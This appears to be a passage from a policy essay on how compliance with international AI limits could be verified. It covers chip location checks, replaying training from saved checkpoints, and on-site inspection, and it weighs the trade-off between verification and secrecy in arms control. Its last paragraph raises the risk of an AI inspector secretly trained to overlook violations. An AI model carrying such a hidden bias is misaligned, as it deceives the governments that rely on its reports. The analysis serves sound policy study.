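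One promising method is to check where chips are. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, a reply that fast means the chip can't be in mainland China. A cheat can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer without copying the key. The check would help against smuggling, but it wouldn't reveal who is renting the chip or what they are using it for.

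Inspectors could check what chips are doing by asking a data centre's operator to save copies of a model at intervals during training. They could then repeat a small, randomly chosen part of the training on their own machines to see whether it produces the next saved copy. This would expose a false account of how the developer trained that model, but inspectors would also need to know that no other chips were training something else.

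| Method | What it shows | What else it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures | Size and likely power of a site | Very little that rivals can't already see |
| Chip location checks | Roughly where each chip is | Where the owner concentrates its compute |
| Inspectors in the building | Number and type of chips, and how they are connected | The layout and its weak points |
| Repeating parts of the training | Whether the developer described the training truthfully | Weights, data and methods, unless inspectors work under tight restrictions |

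The monitoring methods that reveal the most about compliance also tend to expose the most secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this is the main reason arms control is so rare. An agreement has to make each side's weapons visible enough to prove compliance, but not so visible that the other side could use the information to attack. Often no level of inspection does both, and states accept an arms race instead. Iraq had some reason to fear this in the 1990s. American officials admitted in 1999 that American spies had worked undercover on the UN teams inspecting its weapons programmes.

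The problem is especially awkward for MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will lead to inspections, because rivals won't accept limits that nobody can enforce. But the threat of sabotage that pushes a state towards inspections also makes them more dangerous to accept, because the state would be showing its data centres to the country that had planned how to disable them. Inspectors who saw a developer's methods could also help their own country copy them.

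Katzke and Futerman report related work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that arms control is easiest when inspectors can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and when the technology isn't integrated into the rest of the economy and armed forces. Ordinary AI meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the largest data centres and would stay separate from everyday AI until it was finished. This seems too hopeful, because companies build their largest data centres to serve customers as well as to train models, and Abecassis's point about programming suggests that a commercial project could produce a dangerous model without aiming to. Katzke and Futerman also accept that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips.

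States might ease the trade-off by keeping military AI in separate buildings, so that inspectors at civilian sites would see fewer secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja also mention inspections by AI. An AI inspector could read a company's code and records, report only whether it had found a violation, and then be erased. Both governments would have to trust the inspector, and each would need to be sure the other had not secretly trained it to overlook violations.
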